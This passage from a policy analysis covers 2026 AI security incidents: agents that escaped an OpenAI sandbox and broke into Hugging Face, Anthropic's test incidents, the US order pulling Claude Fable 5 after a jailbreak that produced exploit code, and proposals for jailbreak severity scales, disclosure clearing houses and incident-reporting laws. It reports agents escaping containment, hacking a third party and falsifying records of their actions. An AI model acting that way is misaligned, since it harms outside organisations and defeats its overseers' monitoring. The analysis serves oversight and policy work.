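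The breach fills a gap in the evidence about s, the amount that a model's help adds to an attacker's chance of success. RAND's agents had attacked practice systems with known weaknesses and no defenders. The agents in the breach found new weaknesses in the systems of Hugging Face, a real company with a security team, without a person guiding each step. Someone using such agents would need far less skill than a traditional hacker. They could gain access by getting past a provider's safeguards, or by using an open-weight model once one caught up. Open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to catch up in hacking.

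An escape provides no evidence about the other factors in the formula. It also doesn't show that the agents would have succeeded equally against a bank or a power grid. Hugging Face runs data and code that strangers upload, so an intruder has more ways in than at many companies.

The agents that escaped harmed outsiders even though nobody had jailbroken them, stolen them or released their weights. The argument about misuse leaves out this danger. As AISI also points out, restricting the public's access to a model would do nothing about it.

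### Is the alarm directing governments to the wrong fixes?

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, written for the legal publication Lawfare, Klonick (2026) argues that people have drawn the wrong lesson from the breach. She thinks it shows that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, not that AI went rogue. OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident", which makes its models sound powerful and draws attention away from its own mistakes.

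In *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests*, security specialist Paganini (2026) similarly blames weak isolation and agents with too much access, and rejects headlines about an AI takeover. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) also trace the incidents to preventable weaknesses in environments that people built. Specialists at the Black Hat security conference in August told Axios that agents had gone beyond their tests before, and that they were surprised by how poorly the AI companies were watching for it. Months earlier, for instance, an agent built by the security company Xbow had stolen credentials and explored a target's internal systems after staff forgot to turn on its guardrails.

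Much of this is right. OpenAI's staff saw an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, a management failure that would have been serious with any dangerous technology. Anthropic says its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. If a government only restricted who can use chatbots, both problems would remain.

The breach can't be only hype, because Hugging Face detected it before OpenAI had said anything. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told KQED that this was the first very big example of a highly capable model escaping in a way that harmed a third party. Better isolation may not be enough, since OpenAI did have a sandbox and the agents found new flaws in it after the company had repaired others. Researchers told Axios that improved security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents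 become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). One of them, Ajeya Cotra, said the agents had kept coordinating even after they found the answers.

Anthropic's change of mind also weakens the view that these were only ordinary security failures. The company first said that Claude had reasonably mistaken real systems for simulated ones. That explanation was more flattering to its models, and Anthropic withdrew it after a closer investigation. The company does have a stake in how people interpret the incidents, since it cites them in support of a coordinated slowdown in AI development.

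Both sides' evidence supports stricter standards for isolating test agents, live monitoring by people with the authority to stop a run, and prompt notice to anyone whose systems an agent has entered. The delays make a strong case for prompt notice. Google's three break-ins took place in May, and the public learned of them in September. The escapes offer much less support for limiting what the public can do with released models. The case for those limits depends on evidence about jailbreaks, uplift and open weights.

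## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government responded to a jailbreak by ordering the company to cut off foreigners' access to the model. Anthropic took it offline for everyone. This is the only known case of a government acting on a jailbreak within days. But officials acted before anyone had shown publicly how much the jailbreak would help an attacker, and most of the evidence on that still comes from Anthropic, the company they were restricting.

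### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. For one flaw, it also wrote code showing how to exploit it. CNAS writes that reports of jailbreaks by Amazon and several other companies reached US officials within days.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government did not order a general shutdown. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic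 could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its older models stayed online.

On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

### What each side said

The government's reasons are known mainly secondhand. CNAS reports that the administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". It also reports that the Commerce Department issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, which suggests that officials had already raised the problem with the company. In its statement that evening, Anthropic mentioned no such request, said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and called the order a misunderstanding.

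On 12 June, Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws. Its longer account of 30 June was less reassuring because it added that Fable 5 had written exploit code for one flaw, though the company still considered the jailbreak minor.

Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with weaker models. It says many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also tested whether eight models could produce the exploit, and all of them could, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

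The comparison shows that Amazon's examples were easy, but someone can demonstrate a serious bypass on an easy task. It doesn't show whether the same technique would have unlocked harder ones, which matters more. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the hacking skills unique to its strongest models, but hasn't published tests that would let outsiders check. It also doesn't say how much guidance the weaker models received, and finding a flaw is much easier for a model that has been pointed to the right part of a program.

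Anthropic describes what Fable 5 did as routine defensive work that its safeguards blocked only out of caution. But it also lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should stop. The description may be fair, since defenders often write short demonstrations that a flaw is real, and these are far from finished attacks. Still, an official who saw the model produce exploit code could reasonably conclude that a safeguard had partly failed.

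Several important claims rest on Anthropic's word alone:

- The government's evidence was only verbal.
- Weaker models could match everything in the Amazon report.
- The repaired safeguards block the technique in over 99% of cases.
- Researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong".

Anthropic had an obvious interest in all four. The government's decision to lift the order fits the company's account, but officials may have lifted it because the repair satisfied them, not because they accepted that the jailbreak had been harmless. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's July test found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. This is independent evidence about the safeguards, but the test took place after the repair, so it can't show how well they worked on 12 June.

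### Why export controls fitted badly

Export controls restrict which foreigners can receive sensitive goods and technology. They can apply inside the United States too, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national there may count as a "deemed export". *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of these powers to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

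The order's main appeal was speed. It took effect on a Friday afternoon, leaving attackers little time to exploit the jailbreak. But nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to identify its users' nationalities, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital's security team lost access.

Sorting users by nationality would have been difficult even with more notice. Greenberg Traurig explains that many people use a model without logging in to it, because their company's software sends requests for them. A business with Fable 5 built into its coding tools might have had to check the nationality of every employee and contractor who could trigger a request, and to trace requests from its automated agents.

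The inclusion of Mythos 5 is harder to understand. A Fable 5 jailbreak is of little use to people who already have Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Its users were selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, and they lost access for at least two weeks. Officials may have wanted to restrict the underlying model until they understood the problem. If so, the restriction also hindered defenders who could have used that time to fix software.

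The order also left available weaker models that, according to Anthropic, could do the same things. If Anthropic is right, attackers lost almost nothing; otherwise, the order may have kept a dangerous tool from them for 18 days. The order could restrict access only because Fable 5 was not an open-weight model.

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough to recall a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying that standard to every company would essentially halt new frontier releases. Test results support this argument, since specialists keep finding at least narrow jailbreaks even in the best-defended models. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a law that set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

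### What the company changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

The 99% figure applies to one technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would block variations of it. Shen and colleagues found in 2023 that light rewording could get jailbreaks past a fix. A better test would have measured how long a skilled team needed to get the jailbreak working again.

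On the day the government lifted the order, Anthropic published commitments to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Much of this extended work already under way, some of it connected with the executive order of 2 June. But Anthropic was not in a strong position to bargain while its newest products were offline, and it is hard to know how much it would have offered otherwise.

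### Two ways to grade a jailbreak

Officials had no agreed standard for deciding whether the Amazon finding justified an order. Two proposals for one appeared within weeks. CNAS published its criteria on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Anthropic outlined its own on 30 June and then released a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

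| What the criterion measures | Anthropic and partners | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Help beyond what attackers can already get | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests the jailbreak works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Length and complexity of the tasks it works on | No separate criterion | Depth |
| Effort needed to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponisation | No separate criterion |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

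Anthropic's draft gives more detailed rules for scoring. Capability gain scores lower if the model produces many false leads, because the attacker then needs expertise to sort through them. Breadth is zero if the technique works on only one software flaw. Ease of weaponisation measures the effort and skill needed after the attacker has learned the technique. Discoverability gets the full score if the technique is public, and zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or a trusted researcher is keeping it confidential.

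The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. On such a scale, adding scores is roughly like multiplying the quantities behind them:

log(b × s) = log b + log s

The scale therefore resembles the formula for extra attacks, which multiplies the chance of getting past the safeguards (b) by how much the model's help raises the chance of success (s). If the help adds nothing, the product is zero however easy the jailbreak is. A sum of scores would not be zero, so the draft needs a separate rule that stops scoring when capability gain is zero. The resemblance is loose because Anthropic calls its scale logarithmic only "in spirit".

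The total sets the minimum level. Anthropic can raise the level, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or if no fix will be ready soon, but can't lower it. This prevents a company from dismissing a high total, but the company could still choose low scores in the first place.

CNAS designed its criteria for the government but gives no numbers or rule for combining them, so two officials could apply them to the same jailbreak and reach different conclusions. But CNAS is right to treat depth separately. A jailbreak that works for one question may fail when a model has to carry out a long attack as an agent, which is the kind of task where models now help hackers most. The UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5, for example, took much longer to extend to agent tasks.

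CNAS also links the response to the severity of the jailbreak. The mildest option is to fix the jailbreak itself. Stronger ones include correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with verified identities, and cutting off the public. The government could also help likely targets improve their defences. In June, the government went almost directly to the strongest option.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, and compares it to CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate software flaws. If the industry adopts one scale, a government will at least be able to compare reports from different companies.

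### Scoring the Amazon and GAO findings

The Amazon finding is a natural first test of Anthropic's scale, and GAO's covert test of four chatbots is a useful second. The scale covers only hacking, so it doesn't strictly apply to the attack plans in GAO's test, but the same four criteria make sense for them.

| Criterion | Amazon finding | GAO result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, if Anthropic's comparison is right | Above 0, if GAO's estimate of the time saved is right |
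| Breadth | Probably low, but above 0 | Unknown |
| Ease of weaponisation | Unknown | High for a plan, unknown for an attack |
| Discoverability | Low if the technique stayed private | High |
| Overall level | CJS-0 | Too little evidence |

In Amazon's case, the first row, capability gain, could settle the rating. If weaker models could do everything the jailbreak got Fable 5 to do, the capability gain is zero, scoring stops, and the jailbreak that led to Fable 5 being taken offline gets the lowest possible rating.

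If the weaker models succeeded only because Anthropic's staff told them where to look, capability gain could be above zero, and the other criteria would count. The technique revealed more than one flaw, so its breadth would also be above zero, but nobody has published how many kinds of attack it worked on. The effort needed to turn it into a real attack is also unknown. Discoverability would be low if only Amazon's researchers and a few officials knew the technique. It would be higher if the other companies that CNAS mentions had found it independently, because several teams would have needed only days to do so. The overall level could be anything from low to fairly serious.

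The result therefore depends on a comparison that Anthropic ran itself, using a criterion it helped write after the dispute began. The criterion is still sensible, and close to what Kapoor and colleagues call marginal risk, but an independent tester should run the comparison.

GAO found no new information in the plans but estimated that the chatbots had saved a great deal of time. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a jailbreak can count as severe under Anthropic's draft if it greatly reduces the time needed for a harmful task, even when the capability isn't new. GAO's estimate would therefore justify a score above zero, but we can't tell how far above without a comparison group.

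GAO tested each chatbot on only one scenario, so the test provides almost no evidence about breadth. GAO used common techniques, which suggests they are easy to discover. Getting a plan took little effort, but GAO didn't test how hard it would be to carry one out.

CNAS's criteria leave similar gaps. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's technique is narrow and that what it unlocks is minor, but the technique's depth isn't public. GAO's exchanges went on for hours, but that alone doesn't show whether the same techniques would work for an agent carrying out a long task. A severity scale can help investigators identify which facts they need, but they would still need tests to establish them.

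### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

Amazon's finding reached the government quickly, but an independent researcher with the same finding might have struggled to get anyone's attention. In their August article, Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where such programmes exist.

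The existing reporting routes are narrow. To report a jailbreak that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher must be accepted into a company's programme, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit the finding to graders whose criteria are secret. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers and communications. Neither clearly allows researchers to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

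Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak before the fix is ready would help criminals. Software researchers have traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the company repairs it, after which they can publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that permanent secrecy goes further than safety requires and mostly protects companies' reputations. It also drives some researchers away. Many post their jailbreaks on social media instead, where the developer and everyone else learn about them at the same time.

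Researchers also face legal risks. Trying to get harmful answers violates the companies' terms of use, and the promises that protect people who report ordinary software flaws may not cover jailbreaks. Companies have a legal reason to leave reports unanswered, because a written record that a company knew about a danger could later help someone sue it for negligence. This is a plausible explanation for unanswered reports, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show that any company has ignored one for this reason.

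Companies that accept reports also rate their severity, despite having an incentive to play down the danger. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has contacts at most of the companies, but even it finds that they dispute its severity ratings, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't guarantee to act. Gleave has a stake in this dispute, but the reporting programmes' public rules support much of the complaint.

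The June order seems to have improved one of these programmes. Soon afterwards, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Its biological and chemical programme stayed closed, although the potential harm there is at least as great. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains the difference. One company's behaviour is weak evidence, but the timing supports their conclusion.

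### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over much of this work. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It contacts every company whose products are affected, helps arrange repairs, and publishes a warning once the repairs are ready, so no single company can suppress the finding.

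A clearing house for AI would check who is submitting a report, because a working jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous to pass around. Outside specialists would help judge whether the model's answers were accurate and harmful. The clearing house would then notify the affected developers and the government at the same time, under an embargo. Once the embargo ended, the researcher could publish, get credit and receive a reward funded by the developers.

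Parts of this already exist. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which member companies share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use the agreement. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers choose to respond.

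A clearing house might have settled the main factual dispute about Fable 5 by repeating Amazon's jailbreak, trying it on harder tasks, and running the same tasks on weaker models, all without relying on Anthropic. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to lead a standing government process that would do similar work. Government agencies can get classified information and act on what they find. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order, so companies might worry that the agency judging their jailbreaks was too close to the officials who decide their punishment. An independent clearing house would avoid this problem, but it couldn't make a company fix anything.

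According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google thinks disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and says people should use the reporting buttons in its products instead. When the two tried the buttons, they could label an answer as unsafe but could not explain the jailbreak that produced it, and they got no acknowledgement. They also dispute that fixes must take so long, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

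The Fable 5 case partly supports both sides. Anthropic built a classifier against Amazon's technique in less than three weeks, so a specific report can lead to a quick repair. But the classifier also blocked more harmless work, and nobody has shown that it stops every variation. A jailbreak fix usually makes one kind of attack harder, whereas a software patch can often remove a flaw completely, so an embargo designed for software might end while similar jailbreaks still work. That is a good reason to allow longer embargoes and publish fewer details, but not to leave researchers with nowhere to send dangerous findings.

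A clearing house would also create a new risk, since a collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to thieves. And it could do little about open-weight models, which developers can't fix after release.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Shared standards could make severity ratings more consistent, but if the companies control the body, they will still be grading themselves.

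### Limits on the government's power

The government's judgement needs checking as well as the companies'. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. It argues that this endangers constitutionally protected expression, and that rules for the government are as urgent as rules for the companies.

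The June order illustrates the first problem. By Anthropic's account, the government gave no detailed reasons in writing and no chance to respond before the order took effect. Millions of customers lost a product because of evidence they could not see. A government that can issue orders this way could also use them against a company it disliked, or to win concessions that no law requires. Nothing public shows that this happened in June, but it would be hard to detect without detailed written reasons.

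This case less clearly shows a danger to expression. People use chatbots to write, learn and argue, so taking one away can interfere with speech. But the order targeted two models for their hacking ability, and Anthropic's other models remained available. The concern would be much stronger if officials restricted a model for the opinions it expressed.

Strict limits would also have a drawback. If a jailbreak really did let thousands of people attack hospitals, a government that had to finish a long hearing first would act too late. A law could let an emergency order take effect at once but expire within days unless officials gave written reasons and an independent laboratory reproduced the jailbreak. It could also require officials to choose the narrowest measure that would work. In June, that might have meant blocking the use of Fable 5 for security work for a few weeks while leaving it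 available for everything else.

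## What governments have done

By December 2026, the United States still had no federal law written for frontier models. It had an executive order that depended on companies' cooperation, promises from six companies, and several investigations under older laws. California and the European Union had binding rules, but these covered only some of the events of 2026.

### The executive order of 2 June

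President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 a week before Anthropic released Fable 5, so the order was not a response to the Fable 5 jailbreak or the Hugging Face breach. An analysis on the legal news site Mondaq attributes the order to more capable models emerging, and calls it a notable departure for an administration that had resisted rules on AI. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had been working with officials on the approach for ten weeks, which means the work began in late April, the month the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders.

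Much of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) concerns defence. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government systems. Agencies must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Organisations like these tend to be the last to improve their defences.

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearing house with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its members coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the ones they find, and help distribute patches. It deals with flaws in ordinary software, which a capable model might find, whereas the clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would deal with jailbreaks, which are ways past a model's own safeguards.

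On 14 July, the White House, the Treasury and two other departments launched GOLD EAGLE, a standing body through which the government and AI companies coordinate voluntarily, according to records requests by the advocacy group Protect Democracy (2026). The timing and the Treasury's role suggest that GOLD EAGLE is the clearing house or is closely connected with it. The clearing house may be short of money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provides no new funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearing house in its 2027 budget. It also warns that a government collection of sensitive details about models and security threats would attract hackers.

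The order set up a voluntary review of frontier models. Agencies design classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

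The thirty days are short compared with the four to seven months that open-weight models take to catch up in hacking, but they come before anyone outside the company has the model. Whether defenders benefit depends on how much the agencies tell them. The review doesn't cover biological weapons, and the order doesn't require a company to fix a jailbreak or keep a test agent off the internet.

### A testing framework that the public can't read

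Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary review. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House went over the resulting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In a coalition letter that month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to release it.

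Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers who knew the exact test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. But a company also needs to know whether its model is covered, and outsiders can't judge a review whose rules they have never seen. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep the tests classified but publish the level of capability or computing power that triggers a review. Export controls on computer hardware already use public limits on things like processor speed.

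In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He points out that nobody outside it knows which models it covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The order rules out licences, but the label is partly accurate. After June, every developer knew the government could force a model offline within hours, which makes it risky to decline a voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' willingness to comply.

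CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, was examining models well before the June order. Its parent agency had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements didn't require anyone to publish the results, and they left out other frontier developers. CAISI later tested Fable 5's safeguards, so its work addresses bypasses. But under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and CAISI's parent agency is only one of the bodies officials must consult.

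### Promises with dates

On 29 September, after a summer of disclosures about escaped agents, Trump met the heads of several AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment centres on independent audits and stronger internal controls. The phrase "morally binding" suggests that breaking the commitment would not be illegal.

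Days later, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It began work in mid-October with a 120-day clock and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The September promises had no deadlines. In December, the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

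| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that watches for safety problems in its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| A public schedule for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic company rules for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

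OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after a security alert in June, a weakness that an internal monitoring team is meant to address. Such a team might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if it had the authority to stop a test, but probably not if it could only write memos.

The audits are harder to assess because each company hires its own auditor and the auditors have no deadline. The promises also cover only the six companies that made them. Those six do not include Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison, or any Chinese developer.

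### Investigations under older laws

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident and warned that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed all relevant documents on 20 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September, and by the time he issued a subpoena on 30 September, he was investigating multiple "incidents".

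The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

These investigations have more legal force than the White House accord, because companies must respond to subpoenas. They could also produce a better record of what happened than the companies' own accounts. But the laws behind them fit the problem imperfectly. Consumer protection law mainly covers businesses that mislead their customers or treat them unfairly, and Hugging Face was not harmed as a customer of OpenAI. Investigators may find it easier to prove that a company exaggerated its safety measures than that it tested a model carelessly.

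The FTC's chairman also helps lead the task force that negotiates voluntary promises with the same companies. This gives the task force some leverage, but a company under investigation may find it hard to tell whether a request is a threat.

Dempsey thinks much of the activity since July may be "churn", though some of it could have real effects. As of early December, the investigations had put no new general duty on developers.

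### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face breach

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first state law of its kind. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

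Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines four kinds:

| Reportable incident | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury | Nobody died or was injured |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No known harm near this scale |
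| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody died or was injured |
| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this | Arguable |

The third row shows the law's main gap. The breach was about as clear a loss of control as any on record, but it didn't count under the law because it harmed computers rather than people.

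The fourth row is a closer case. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion may not apply. It covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents falsified some records of their actions, and a regulator could argue that this was deception outside the purpose of the test.

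The regulator would still have to show that the deception was meant to defeat OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and that it revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that it had deliberately removed safeguards and told the models to hack, so the behaviour showed little about the risk from its products. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, agrees with KQED that California's law would not have required a report of the breach, and thinks similar laws in Illinois and New York would not have either.

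Removing the injury condition would help, but the deadline matters too. Suppose that any loss of control counted. The due date would depend on when OpenAI "discovered" it:

| If discovery was | Report due after 15 days | Compared with the attack of 11–13 July |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, when agents first got online without permission | 10 June | A month before |
| 27 June, when an alert led staff to the agents' message board | 12 July | During it |
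| 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | 4 August | Three weeks after |

If the last date applied, the report would have been due two weeks after OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July. Only an early date would have given the state a chance to intervene. But a company that doesn't recognise the first signs as an incident won't report them, whatever the deadline.

The report also goes to a state office, which doesn't have to warn the victim. Hugging Face would have learned nothing from it unless officials or OpenAI chose to tell the company. A duty to notify the affected organisations would do more good in cases like Google's, which the public didn't learn about for months.

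Industry pressure partly explains the law's limits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill by state senator Scott Wiener and signed this one only after Wiener softened it. Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong but doesn't think the work is finished.

SB 53 also barely covers jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak of a frontier model does not in itself count as a critical safety incident, even if the developer knows that it lets users get help with weapons. The developer must report it only if catastrophic harm follows, by which point a warning is of little use.

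### New York and the FRONTIER Act

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. A 72-hour deadline counted from the 27 June alert would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the attack. But a shorter deadline helps only if an incident meets the definition, and Bailey concludes that this one would not have.

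The main bill in Congress, H.R. 9925, would close part of the gap. It was introduced on 23 July, and its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

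The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists nearly the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53, but drops the requirement of death or injury for two of them. "Loss of control" of a frontier model would count on its own. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but it would be hard to argue that the Hugging Face breach fell outside it. A jailbreak that caused no catastrophic harm would still not count.

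The bill also covers models that the public never sees. A large developer would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally as well as whether to release it. It would need a yearly audit by a third party with no financial interest in the company. The largest developers would also face assessments by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department.

Company size determines most of these duties:

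| Category | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Officials could raise these thresholds, and the threshold for training computation, but they couldn't lower them. This makes sense if the aim is to regulate only the leading companies, whose costs keep rising, but less so if the aim is to prevent misuse, because any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach. In a few years, a developer might spend too little to be covered and still produce a model as dangerous as today's best.

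The bill excludes information that people can already get in similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore couldn't claim this exclusion on the grounds that a rival's model gives the same answers. Anthropic's jailbreak scale, by contrast, includes weaker models in the baseline for judging marginal risk. Another clause in the bill limits its rule on weapons to help that is "not publicly available", so developers could still argue about whether rivals' models count.

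Even if the bill passed quickly, it would take time to have an effect. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements, and developers would generally have a year from enactment to publish their plans and arrange an audit. Open-weight models could catch up with frontier models in hacking once or twice during that year.

### Prospects in the new Congress

H.R. 9925 will expire if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Several other proposals face the same deadline. The broader Great American AI Act would combine transparency rules, audits and security testing. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders about incidents. The Congressional Research Service also lists a civil rights bill that would require developers to evaluate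 some models before deployment.

Democrats won both houses in November. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This shows the subject has become politically important. But the question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills, and the result doesn't show how many voters care about jailbreaks or escaped agents.

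Hickok and Rotenberg worry that the Senate will repeat a mistake from 2023, when its leader held much of the discussion of AI in private. H.R. 9925 has bipartisan support, so some version of it is a plausible starting point. Any bill will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and his administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments.

### Europe, Britain, China and Australia

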